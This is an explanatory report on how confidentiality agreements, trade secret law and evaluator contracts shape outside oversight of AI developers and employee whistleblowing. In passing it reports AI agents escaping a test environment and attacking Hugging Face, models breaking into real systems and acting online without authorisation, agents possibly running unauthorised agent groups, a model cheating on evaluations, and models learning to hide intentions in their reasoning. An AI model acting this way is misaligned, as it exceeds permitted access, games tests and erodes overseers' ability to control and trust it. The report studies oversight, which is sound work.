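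A contract may also restrict what evaluators can tell readers about the restrictions. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential material and would not judge its conclusions, and it says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Involving a communications team also fits poorly with a check for confidential material, because lawyers and engineers are better placed to recognise a trade secret.

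METR negotiated better terms for the *Frontier Risk Report*. The four companies could decide which of their private information METR disclosed, but they had no right to approve the report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. It was able to publish the uncomfortable conclusion that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started running small groups of agents without permission, though these groups would not have withstood a serious effort to stop them.

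These terms still left the companies considerable control. Any of them could have withdrawn before approving the use of its information, and the public would never have known that it had taken part. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that redactions removed some interesting supporting details.

METR also acknowledges holding back in ways that no contract required. Because it depends on good working relationships with companies, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the participants. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Better contracts would not fully solve this problem, because an evaluator that relies on companies for future access has reason to soften its criticism.

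### When an evaluator vouches for redactions

A developer that removes trade secrets from a report can ask an outsider to confirm that it removed nothing else. Anthropic did this in 2025 for a report on whether its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might sabotage people's work. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team the full text and the planned public version on 20 August. METR published its review ten weeks later.

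METR compared the unredacted report with the public version and assessed whether Anthropic's stated reasons for the redactions were sound, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had removed details about its data filtering and model training, the differences between its models, and the progress of its internal research. METR thought that competitors could plausibly benefit from such details and that the redactions were justified on balance. It also confirmed that the public version marked every redaction, which readers could not have checked themselves.

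One redacted figure did matter to METR's conclusions. It was Anthropic's estimate of how much more computation, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. METR agreed that the number should stay private but persuaded Anthropic to tell readers that METR had seen it. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement of the estimate, which METR could not verify directly and took partly on trust.

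The review also changed what Anthropic believed about its model. METR sent the company a checklist of assumptions, including that training had put no direct pressure on the model to make its written reasoning look acceptable. Under such pressure, a model might learn to hide bad intentions, which would make its reasoning poor evidence of what it was doing. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that this might be wrong. It revised parts of the report and publicly discussed the issue in a later system card.

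METR could tell readers about this episode but could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist. To check for misrepresentation, METR had planned to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. Their NDA gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text, and Anthropic changed nothing. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and the final version three, partly because Anthropic had fixed problems in the meantime.

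Vouching for redactions covers only information that the developer included in the document. When METR reviewed Anthropic's later report on Claude Opus 4.6, it sent more than two dozen questions and withdrew or softened several objections because of the answers. METR marked one of these objections as "resolved by private correspondence". Readers learn that Anthropic explained why the model had become more willing to help with safety research, but not what the explanation was.

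METR made some private facts public. One was that an automated scan of Anthropic's training environments had failed on 4 per cent of them. Another was that a test of covert sabotage had flaws that probably made the model look more capable than it was. METR did not review whether each fact that Anthropic shared privately belonged in the public report.

### Has confidentiality blocked a finding?

There appears to be no public case of a developer using publication review to suppress an evaluator's conclusion about safety. OpenAI approved METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol even though METR wrote that it had detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR also criticised Anthropic's published account of its staff survey, which METR knew from confidential correspondence to be inaccurate. METR (2026) then published both its original review and an updated one,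 and explained the differences.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company might suppress a report without leaving a trace. If a contract makes both the results and its own terms confidential, an evaluator may be unable to disclose that the company blocked a report. An evaluator who spoke anyway could face a lawsuit, and whistleblower laws mostly protect employees. The public record is therefore bound to overrepresent cases in which companies behaved well.

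Confidentiality has certainly delayed some disclosures, as when Epoch's contract kept it from naming OpenAI as the sponsor of FrontierMath.

A company can also limit findings by limiting what the evaluator investigates. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a 37-page account on the same August day that METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total, and that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions.

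Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, acknowledges that OpenAI defined the incident as the period from 7 to 13 July. Readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation* on LessWrong objected that the agents' activity had started earlier and continued later. They also pointed out that the investigators could not question the main model involved. Without access to it, the investigators could not test whether it would behave the same way in slightly different circumstances. OpenAI did invite the investigators back twice when the original two days proved too short.

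Some of those readers suspected that OpenAI was protecting research secrets, and others suspected a cover-up. Neither group had direct evidence. OpenAI had said in July that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted its own researchers' access, which is consistent with concern that the model was dangerous. It may also have been glad to keep the model's design private.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR said a thorough investigation would require letting outsiders run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, which could take weeks or months. Anthropic has since agreed to terms closer to these, after four of its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. Anthropic (2026) says METR may read transcripts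 from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides can extend it.

### Security, cost and embarrassment

Developers would have reasons to restrict outside evaluators even without trade secret law, and the strongest is security. An evaluator that works with several companies is an attractive target for spies and criminals. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

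Testing can itself also be dangerous. OpenAI has described how Irregular, a company that tests its models' hacking abilities, misconfigured an exercise and gave the models access to the public internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an incident at the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, then later lifted the pause and introduced new rules, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. It had also paused its internal tests, which suggests that it was worried about the tests and was not using the incidents as an excuse to keep outsiders away.

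The work needed to support outside evaluators is a more mundane obstacle. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that an early collaboration with METR had required significant scientific and engineering support. A commenter who appeared to know the project blamed constant changes to Anthropic's systems, which made it hard to keep the model running for outsiders, and frequent changes of contact person on both sides. The commenter added "I think without breaking NDA", showing some legal anxiety about even this harmless explanation. The discussion also proposed a rule that once ten people at a laboratory can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to as well.

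Embarrassment is harder to show as a motive because no company gives it as a reason. But a developer can protect its source code without having its communications team approve a report, and METR's reluctance to compare companies protects their reputations more than their secrets. Trade secrecy also does not explain a right to block an evaluator's overall conclusion about a product already on sale, because a contract could protect training methods and computing figures and still let the evaluator publish that conclusion.

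### Towards a standard for auditors

Financial auditors already work on roughly these terms. They read a company's private records, keep them confidential, and give an opinion that the company cannot edit. Investors can learn that the accounts are unreliable without seeing the customer list. The company usually pays its auditor, but the law requires public companies to be audited.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose something similar for AI. They argue that publication alone cannot give the public enough assurance, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Auditors with secure access to private information would check developers' claims and judge their practices against agreed standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels for how much an audit can establish, ranging from a time-limited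 audit of a system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

METR had to accept many of Anthropic's answers in good faith, so its review would have been weak protection against a company determined to mislead it. A favourable review is weaker evidence if the developer supplied most of the information behind it. This is no reason to suspect Anthropic, which corrected its own answer about training pressure.

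The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents several of the largest laboratories, describes a more modest purpose for outside assessment. Its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says that assessments can confirm a company's claims or supplement its expertise "where appropriate". Under that approach, the company decides when an assessment is appropriate.

In late 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent testing organisations, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. A shared standard helps because a single evaluator that insists on better terms may lose the work to one that doesn't. In July 2026 the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, set out practices for outside evaluators on behalf of nine countries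 and the European Union. Neither document can require a developer to give evaluators access.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to an obligation for the companies that have signed it. They must have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risk, in addition to their own tests, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search for suitable evaluators and find none. The code says evaluators need adequate time, and suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. It also says evaluators may need internal data from the model and a version with few safeguards.

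Companies must send the EU's AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality duties permit. If they used no outside evaluator, they must explain why. The code therefore gives evaluators better access but does not override the publication clauses in their contracts.

### Testing a secret without handing it over

Better technology could reduce how much trust these arrangements require. The simplest method is a secure room, where the evaluator works on the developer's premises and computers and takes nothing away without permission. Courts use a similar arrangement for experts who inspect forensic software, and METR's six days at OpenAI followed the same principle. A secure room protects the developer's secrets well but not the evaluator's, because the developer owns the computers and can record every test question.

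A hardware enclave can protect both sides. This is a part of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read them. Suppose an independent evaluator has written the 2,000 power grid tasks and will not show them to the developer, which in turn will not hand over its model. They could proceed as follows:

1. Both sides read and approve a short program that will put the tasks to the model, mark the answers and release only the total.
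2. They load the program into the enclave. The chip issues a signed certificate containing the program's digital fingerprint, and each side checks that it matches the program they approved.
3. The developer sends the encrypted model and the evaluator sends the encrypted tasks, with keys that only the enclave can use.
4. The enclave runs the test, reports that the model completed 600 tasks, and deletes everything else.

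The evaluator learns the score without either seeing the model or showing the developer the tasks. Whether the evaluator may publish the figure of 600 still depends on the contract. The certificate does not prove that the developer supplied the model its customers use. To prove this, the developer would have to publish the model's fingerprint, and somebody would have to check it against the company's servers.

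Releasing only the total can also hide cheating. METR could examine how GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the tasks, and so learned that the model was cheating. An enclave that reported only a score might have counted the cheating as success. The two sides could let the evaluator read a sample of the model's work, but each page would reveal something about the model.

Enclaves can also fail. In October 2025 researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data passing between a protected processor and its memory, then forge certificates. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer can easily get if the machine is in its own data centre, so a neutral host would be safer.

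Cryptographic proofs avoid the need to trust a chip. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer publishes a fingerprint of its model and can then prove mathematically that the model with that fingerprint produced a certain output, without revealing the weights. But these proofs require a lot of computation. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. At that rate, one proof for each of the 2,000 tasks would take 500 hours, or about three weeks. A model that writes a long answer or uses a computer runs thousands of times per task, so the method is not yet practical for this kind of test.

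### Researchers with no contract

Most researchers never sign an agreement with a developer. They can publish without the developer's permission, but they usually have access only to the public product. The terms of service may forbid the tests they want to run, and the company can close their accounts. In late 2023, the artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney could produce near copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned him after he reported his first results, and again when he opened new accounts to continue.

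Trade secret law has little to do with a case like Southen's. He typed requests into a product he had paid for, and the pictures it produced were evidence of possible copyright infringement. Researchers without a contract have more to fear from terms of service, computer crime laws and losing their accounts.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour) for testing models in good faith, provided the researchers follow rules for disclosing what they find. Companies object that criminals could pose as researchers. The paper suggests that universities or other independent bodies could vet applicants, so that companies would not choose their own critics. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

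Even a safe harbour that a company adopts in full gives researchers no additional access and cannot bind prosecutors or copyright owners. When several companies' models share a flaw, permission from one company also doesn't protect a researcher against the others. In 2025 Longpre and a larger group addressed this last problem in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a central body to pass each report to all the developers it concerns.

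Several AI companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but the companies choose which flaws qualify. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes general ways of getting round its content rules if they have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. Research on political bias or poor medical advice might not fit any of the programme's categories. Paying for useful reports also doesn't commit a company to taking no action against researchers whose work it doesn't welcome.

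The EU code contains the most specific promise so far. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including the models' reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing the models or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure and must not misuse personal data, deliberately disrupt the service, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat.

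That procedure must not let the company block or delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. The contract excerpts OpenAI has published contain no such deadline.

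## Do confidentiality agreements keep AI company employees silent?

Employees see more of an AI company than any outside evaluator does, but their employers usually make them promise confidentiality. The clearest evidence that such promises can silence people comes from OpenAI's exit agreements, which became public in 2024. Those agreements relied on contract law and employees' shares in the company, and hardly at all on trade secret law.

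### What a contract adds

Suppose an employee at the company with the power grid tests learns that its newest model completed 600 of the 2,000 tasks, and that managers released it anyway. If she gives a journalist only the number 600, a trade secret claim is doubtful, but she still breaches an NDA that covers test results. The company does not have to prove that the number had any value to rivals to show that she breached the NDA. If she has also signed a non-disparagement clause, she could breach it by calling the company reckless, even if she cited only its press releases.

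Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* says that an NDA can deter a potential whistleblower even when a court might refuse to enforce it. A lawsuit that barely inconveniences a large company can ruin an employee, and the employee has to decide whether to speak before any judge has ruled. Very few people seriously consider refusing to sign an NDA while filling in hiring paperwork. The institute adds that a company with no wish to silence anyone may still adopt a very broad NDA out of caution.

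Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. If the law protected every disclosure by an employee, a developer could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring one person who had access to them. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help someone reproduce it. These reasons justify an NDA that covers training methods or hazardous test tasks, but not a ban on criticism based on public facts.

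### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, the news site Vox reported on the papers that OpenAI gave to departing employees. According to the passages quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, anyone who signed promised never to criticise the company, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed would breach it. Employees who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars.

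Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, he risked about $2 million, or 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He then wrote about his decision on LessWrong. People who had signed could not warn their colleagues about the terms, which may help explain why the equity provision lasted from 2019 to 2024.

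Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said the provision should never have been in its documents and he had not known about it. Vox then obtained more documents, and Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. One letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested units, according to a passage quoted by the blogger Hasnain. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed it. The executives approved the documents by signing them, but they may not have read every clause.

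Altman said OpenAI never cancelled any equity, but the provision may still have worked, because the threat of losing equity could have been enough to persuade people to sign and keep quiet.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also removed the non-disparagement language from its exit papers and released former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A mutual provision also stops the company from criticising the employee. Former employees still had a duty to protect confidential information.

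It is unclear how many people remained bound, because anyone still under a secret agreement could not say so. AIWI repeats a LessWrong post's estimate that more than 500 former employees had been subject to the terms and that only five had publicly confirmed their release. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was releasing most of the former employees. The two reports are compatible, because few people would bother to announce their release.

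### The "right to warn" and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, but no law yet regulated many of the risks that worried them.

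The letter asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. It also asked them to let employees raise concerns publicly, as long as the employees protected trade secrets. It made one exception, asking companies not to retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about a risk after other channels had failed.

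The accusations that accompanied the letter were modest. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the press was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the employees' agreements might have prevented them from saying more. That is plausible, but employees with nothing worse to report could have made the same limited accusations, so broad confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to tell a serious warning from a weak one.

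The other challenge was legal. In June 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, about OpenAI's agreements. A letter to the SEC's chair followed on 1 July. The whistleblowers' law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, said in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) that the contracts blocked employees from raising concerns with federal regulators. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the agreements appeared to require staff to get permission first, although OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar such reports.

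OpenAI also replied that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process, according to heise online's *OpenAI*. This reply addressed only part of the complaint, since a company can allow criticism and still require employees to get permission before contacting a regulator. On 1 August, Grassley (2024), the Republican senator who had obtained the whistleblowers' letter, asked Altman how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had granted it.

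The whistleblowers' lawyer said the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). No SEC penalty against OpenAI over the agreements appears to have become public since.

Former employees have become more outspoken. In April 2025, twelve of them filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity" and accused him of lying to employees about what he knew of the company's practices. Altman had already denied knowing about the equity provision, and Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor. A year earlier, a former employee who had signed the exit papers could have lost their equity for making a statement like this.

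### Limits on what a contract can forbid

American law generally lets adults sign away their rights, but it sets some limits on confidentiality agreements. An SEC rule in force since 2011 forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over the wording of a confidentiality statement, although it knew of no one the wording had stopped.

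The SEC can therefore act against a contract before a company enforces it. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. The employee who knows about the 600 tasks could rely on the rule if the company had misled investors about the result. It would not protect her if she told a journalist or reported a danger unrelated to investors.

California's Labor Code covers more kinds of wrongdoing. It forbids employers to adopt rules that stop employees from reporting suspected violations of any law to the government, or to people in the company who can address them. The Institute for Law & AI considers this the most important existing protection for staff at the leading developers, most of whom work in California.

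The Labor Code provision's main gap is that it does not protect employees who report dangers that involve no violation of law. The institute gives the hypothetical example of a company that lawfully releases a model after tests show that, with a little manipulation, it gives extremely effective help with making biological weapons. California's SB 53 has since extended protection to some reports of catastrophic risk. The Labor Code provision also exempts rules that protect trade secrets, which gives employers a reason to describe their safety findings as trade secrets.

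The public policy doctrine is the most flexible limit on NDAs. It lets judges refuse to enforce a contract that would harm an important public interest, and they have sometimes used it to protect whistleblowers. It is not confined to one agency or one kind of violation, but its results are hard to predict because they depend on the state, the judge and the facts. An employee may not learn whether it protects her until she has spoken and the company has sued.

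Tech Policy Press makes a similar objection to pending federal bills on AI whistleblowers. It argues that the bills would make an NDA unenforceable against someone who had already come forward, but would not help a researcher still wondering whether the company would sue. This argument probably understates the bills' value, because a lawyer can give much firmer advice about a clear statute than about public policy. Still, a company can bring a weak case, and the employee would have to pay to defend it.

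### What companies promise now

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. In the expanded version, OpenAI (2026) tells staff that they are always free to report concerns to outside authorities without notifying the company. It also treats unauthorised disclosures to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct.

When it announced the change, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. Its confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure. OpenAI justified this by citing the technology's importance to national security. The distinction is sensible for model weights, but harder to apply to a test result, which may be both what an employee is concerned about and something the company regards as a trade secret.

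AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of its kind published by a leading AI company and found that it fully or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But AIWI doubted that employees could enforce the policy's promise of no retaliation beyond what statutes already guarantee. Most American technology workers are employed at will, so their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason.

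Anonymity does not fully protect employees who leak information. According to AIWI, press reports in February 2026 described how OpenAI's security team used a special version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. It could read internal messages, emails and documents, and compared them with news articles to identify which employees had access to the leaked information.

Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that it had routinely put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. It said it had never tied the clauses to vested equity and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic now promises that any such clause will let employees raise safety concerns and disclose that the clause exists. The promise about disclosure matters because OpenAI's terms had been secret as well as restrictive.

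In December 2025 Anthropic also published its procedure for reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls the procedure partial because it covers only suspected breaches of that policy.

xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies by late January 2026, according to AIWI. Publication is not the same as quality. In November 2025 Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, rated the policies of eight developers on what it could learn about them. Google's scored 4.9, just ahead of OpenAI's at 4.8 and Anthropic's at 4.7, on a scale where individual criteria went up to 10. Meta scored 2.2 and xAI 1.0. These ratings predate the latest policies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

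Trade secrecy is a poor reason for hiding a whistleblowing policy, which mostly describes procedures and legal guarantees. When the Future of Life Institute asked xAI why it kept its policy private, xAI replied only that the policy applied to its employees. Trade secrecy has come up more in lobbying. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers opposed laws containing whistleblower protections because they could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic later supported SB 53. A developer that AIWI has not named sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish their policies.

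Meta has shown that a large technology company will enforce a non-disparagement agreement. In 2025 it obtained an order against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director who had written a critical book about the company. A British member of parliament said that she faced a $50,000 fine for each breach, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta said in its defence that she had signed the agreement voluntarily. Her book was not mainly about AI safety, but her case could discourage employees at Meta's AI division from speaking out.

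### What employees say

There is little systematic evidence on how AI employees weigh these risks. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* drew on interviews with current and former insiders, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One had avoided asking about the procedures because "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected subtle consequences for using them, but not dismissal. AIWI did not say how many people it interviewed, and it was campaigning at the time for companies to publish their policies. The interviews therefore show that some employees have these fears, but not how common they are.

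AIWI and Coventry University are running a larger survey, which invites employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI to answer anonymous questions about their concerns and what stops them from speaking up. Respondents need not name their employer, which should encourage candour but will make it hard to compare companies. AIWI plans to screen out impostors through its recruitment methods and questions that only insiders should be able to answer. The sample may still be skewed, because employees with a grievance may be keener to take part and the most frightened may stay away. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

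AIWI has also collected 22 cases in which insiders at AI and other technology companies spoke out. Six people gave their names, all after trying internal channels. The other 16 cases, from March 2025 to February 2026, became public anonymously through journalists. This suggests that people still speak out despite their contracts but often do not feel safe doing so openly. The collection cannot show how many others kept quiet.

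### Whom do trade secret suits target?

Developers have used trade secret law against employees, but the prominent cases are about competition. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had planned to join OpenAI, and accused him of taking confidential information about Grok. The next month xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had poached xAI employees and encouraged them to steal secrets, including source code.

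Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI revise its complaint. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI then asked for a six-month pause to investigate, which OpenAI called an attempt to "bully" former employees. The judge refused because xAI should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

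On 15 June the judge dismissed the revised complaint without allowing xAI to amend it again. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) adds that the judge distinguished asking a new employee about past work from encouraging theft.

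The ruling makes it harder to sue a company merely for hiring a rival's staff. It helps whistleblowers much less, because anyone who copies internal safety documents is in Li's position rather than OpenAI's. The judge did not decide whether Li had misappropriated anything. An engineer who takes files to a competitor may have broken a duty of confidence, and so may one who takes them to a newspaper. Motive and recipient matter a great deal under the legal exceptions for whistleblowers, but not for the basic claim.

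No AI developer is publicly known to have sued a safety whistleblower for misappropriating trade secrets. The Future of Life Institute's list of whistleblowing incidents at eight developers, which runs to November 2025, includes no such lawsuit, and neither do AIWI's published case summaries. Developers may have sent private threats or gone to arbitration, which is usually confidential, so these records could be incomplete.

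A company has good reasons not to sue a whistleblower. A lawsuit would draw attention to the warning and help confirm that the leaked information was genuine, and it might force the company to give internal documents to the whistleblower's lawyers. Dismissing the employee is quicker and cheaper. Before May 2024, OpenAI could also threaten people's equity, so it had little need to sue.

The lack of lawsuits is weak evidence that employees feel free to speak. If the threat of a lawsuit deterred everyone, there would be nobody to sue. There would also be no lawsuits if developers had no intention of suing and employees had few alarming secrets to reveal. Asking employees what they have chosen not to report, and why, might distinguish between these explanations.

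## Which disclosures by insiders does the law protect?

When an employee reports a danger at an AI company, the company may sue her for revealing a trade secret, and it may dismiss or otherwise punish her. American law deals with these risks separately, and the protections cover different people and different kinds of report. An engineer can therefore be immune from a trade secret claim and still lose her job, or have a legal right to keep her job while the company argues that she misappropriated its secrets.

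### Immunity for revealing a secret

The Defend Trade Secrets Act, in the U.S. Code section titled *Exceptions to prohibitions*, gives whistleblowers immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law. The whistleblower must disclose the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official or to a lawyer, and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal.

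The violation need only be suspected, so an insider keeps the immunity even if an investigation later clears the company. The immunity covers employees, contractors and consultants. A company must mention it in its confidentiality agreements. If the company does not, it cannot recover multiplied damages or legal fees from the person it sues. The immunity does not excuse breaking into a system to obtain the material.

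Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, explains why Congress protected whistleblowers who confide trade secrets to officials or lawyers in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017). Officials and lawyers already have duties to keep secrets, so a company loses nothing to its competitors when an employee confides in them. Congress also understood that a defence available only at trial would help the employee little, because the cost of the lawsuit would already have deterred her. It therefore granted an immunity, which is supposed to end the case near the start.

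Courts have not always applied the law that way. Timothy Loftus was a director at the insurance company Unum. In September 2016, days after the company's lawyers had interviewed him for an internal investigation, he left the office after hours with several boxes of documents and a laptop. He returned the laptop and gave the documents to his lawyer. Unum sued, and the judge refused to dismiss the case because nobody had yet established what the documents contained or whether Loftus planned to use them for anything other than investigating a possible violation of law. The judge also ordered Loftus and his lawyer to hand the documents to the court and destroy their copies.

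Menell thinks this reversed what Congress intended. Almost every whistleblower case begins with someone showing documents to a lawyer before any lawsuit, so a company could defeat the immunity just by questioning the employee's motives. He would require the company to produce concrete evidence of an improper purpose. His reading fits the statute's aim better than the judge's. But the word "solely" makes the employee's purpose decisive, and a judge who has seen only the company's complaint can rarely be sure what that purpose was.

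The same difficulty arose in a case involving the concrete supplier Argos. Christopher Young, an Argos employee, gave company documents to his lawyer and in 2013 filed a whistleblower suit alleging price fixing. The authorities investigated but declined to take up the case. Argos dismissed Young, who joined a competitor, and two years later it sued him over trade secrets. According to Berman Fink Van Horn's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update* (2020), the court refused to dismiss the claim on the ground of immunity because Argos alleged that much of what he took was unrelated to price fixing. The law firm thought the ruling was sound on those facts, but warned that the immunity would offer little protection if an employer could overcome it merely by alleging that some of the documents were irrelevant.

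The immunity defense did succeed in *Christian v. Lannett*, where a drug company brought a trade secret claim against a former employee who had already sued it. Seyfarth Shaw's *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) reports that the company offered no facts suggesting that she or her lawyer meant to show the secrets to anyone but the company. The law firm concluded that the immunity is easier to invoke after filing a lawsuit, since the lawsuit shows what the documents are for.

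These cases suggest that a whistleblower should take few documents. A researcher who gives her lawyer one test report has a strong claim to immunity. If she copies the whole directory, including the training code, the company can make the argument that worked for Argos.

### Dangers that break no law, and disclosures to the press

The immunity depends on a suspected violation of law. Suppose the employee who knows that her company's model completed 600 of the 2,000 power grid tasks wants to warn a federal security official. If the company has broken no law by releasing the model, the immunity does not apply, however serious the danger. She could argue that the number is not a trade secret, or that public policy should excuse her, but Congress wrote the statute partly because the public policy defence was uncertain.

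The immunity does not cover a disclosure to a journalist either, even about an obvious crime. Joshua Callington audited factories and suppliers for UL, which checks whether its customers' suppliers treat workers properly. In 2023 he was a named source for a *New York Times* article about auditors' failure to detect migrant child labour. UL found that he had transferred more than 76,000 documents to his own accounts and shared some with the newspaper. It dismissed him and sued him for misappropriating trade secrets and breaking his confidentiality agreements, among other claims.

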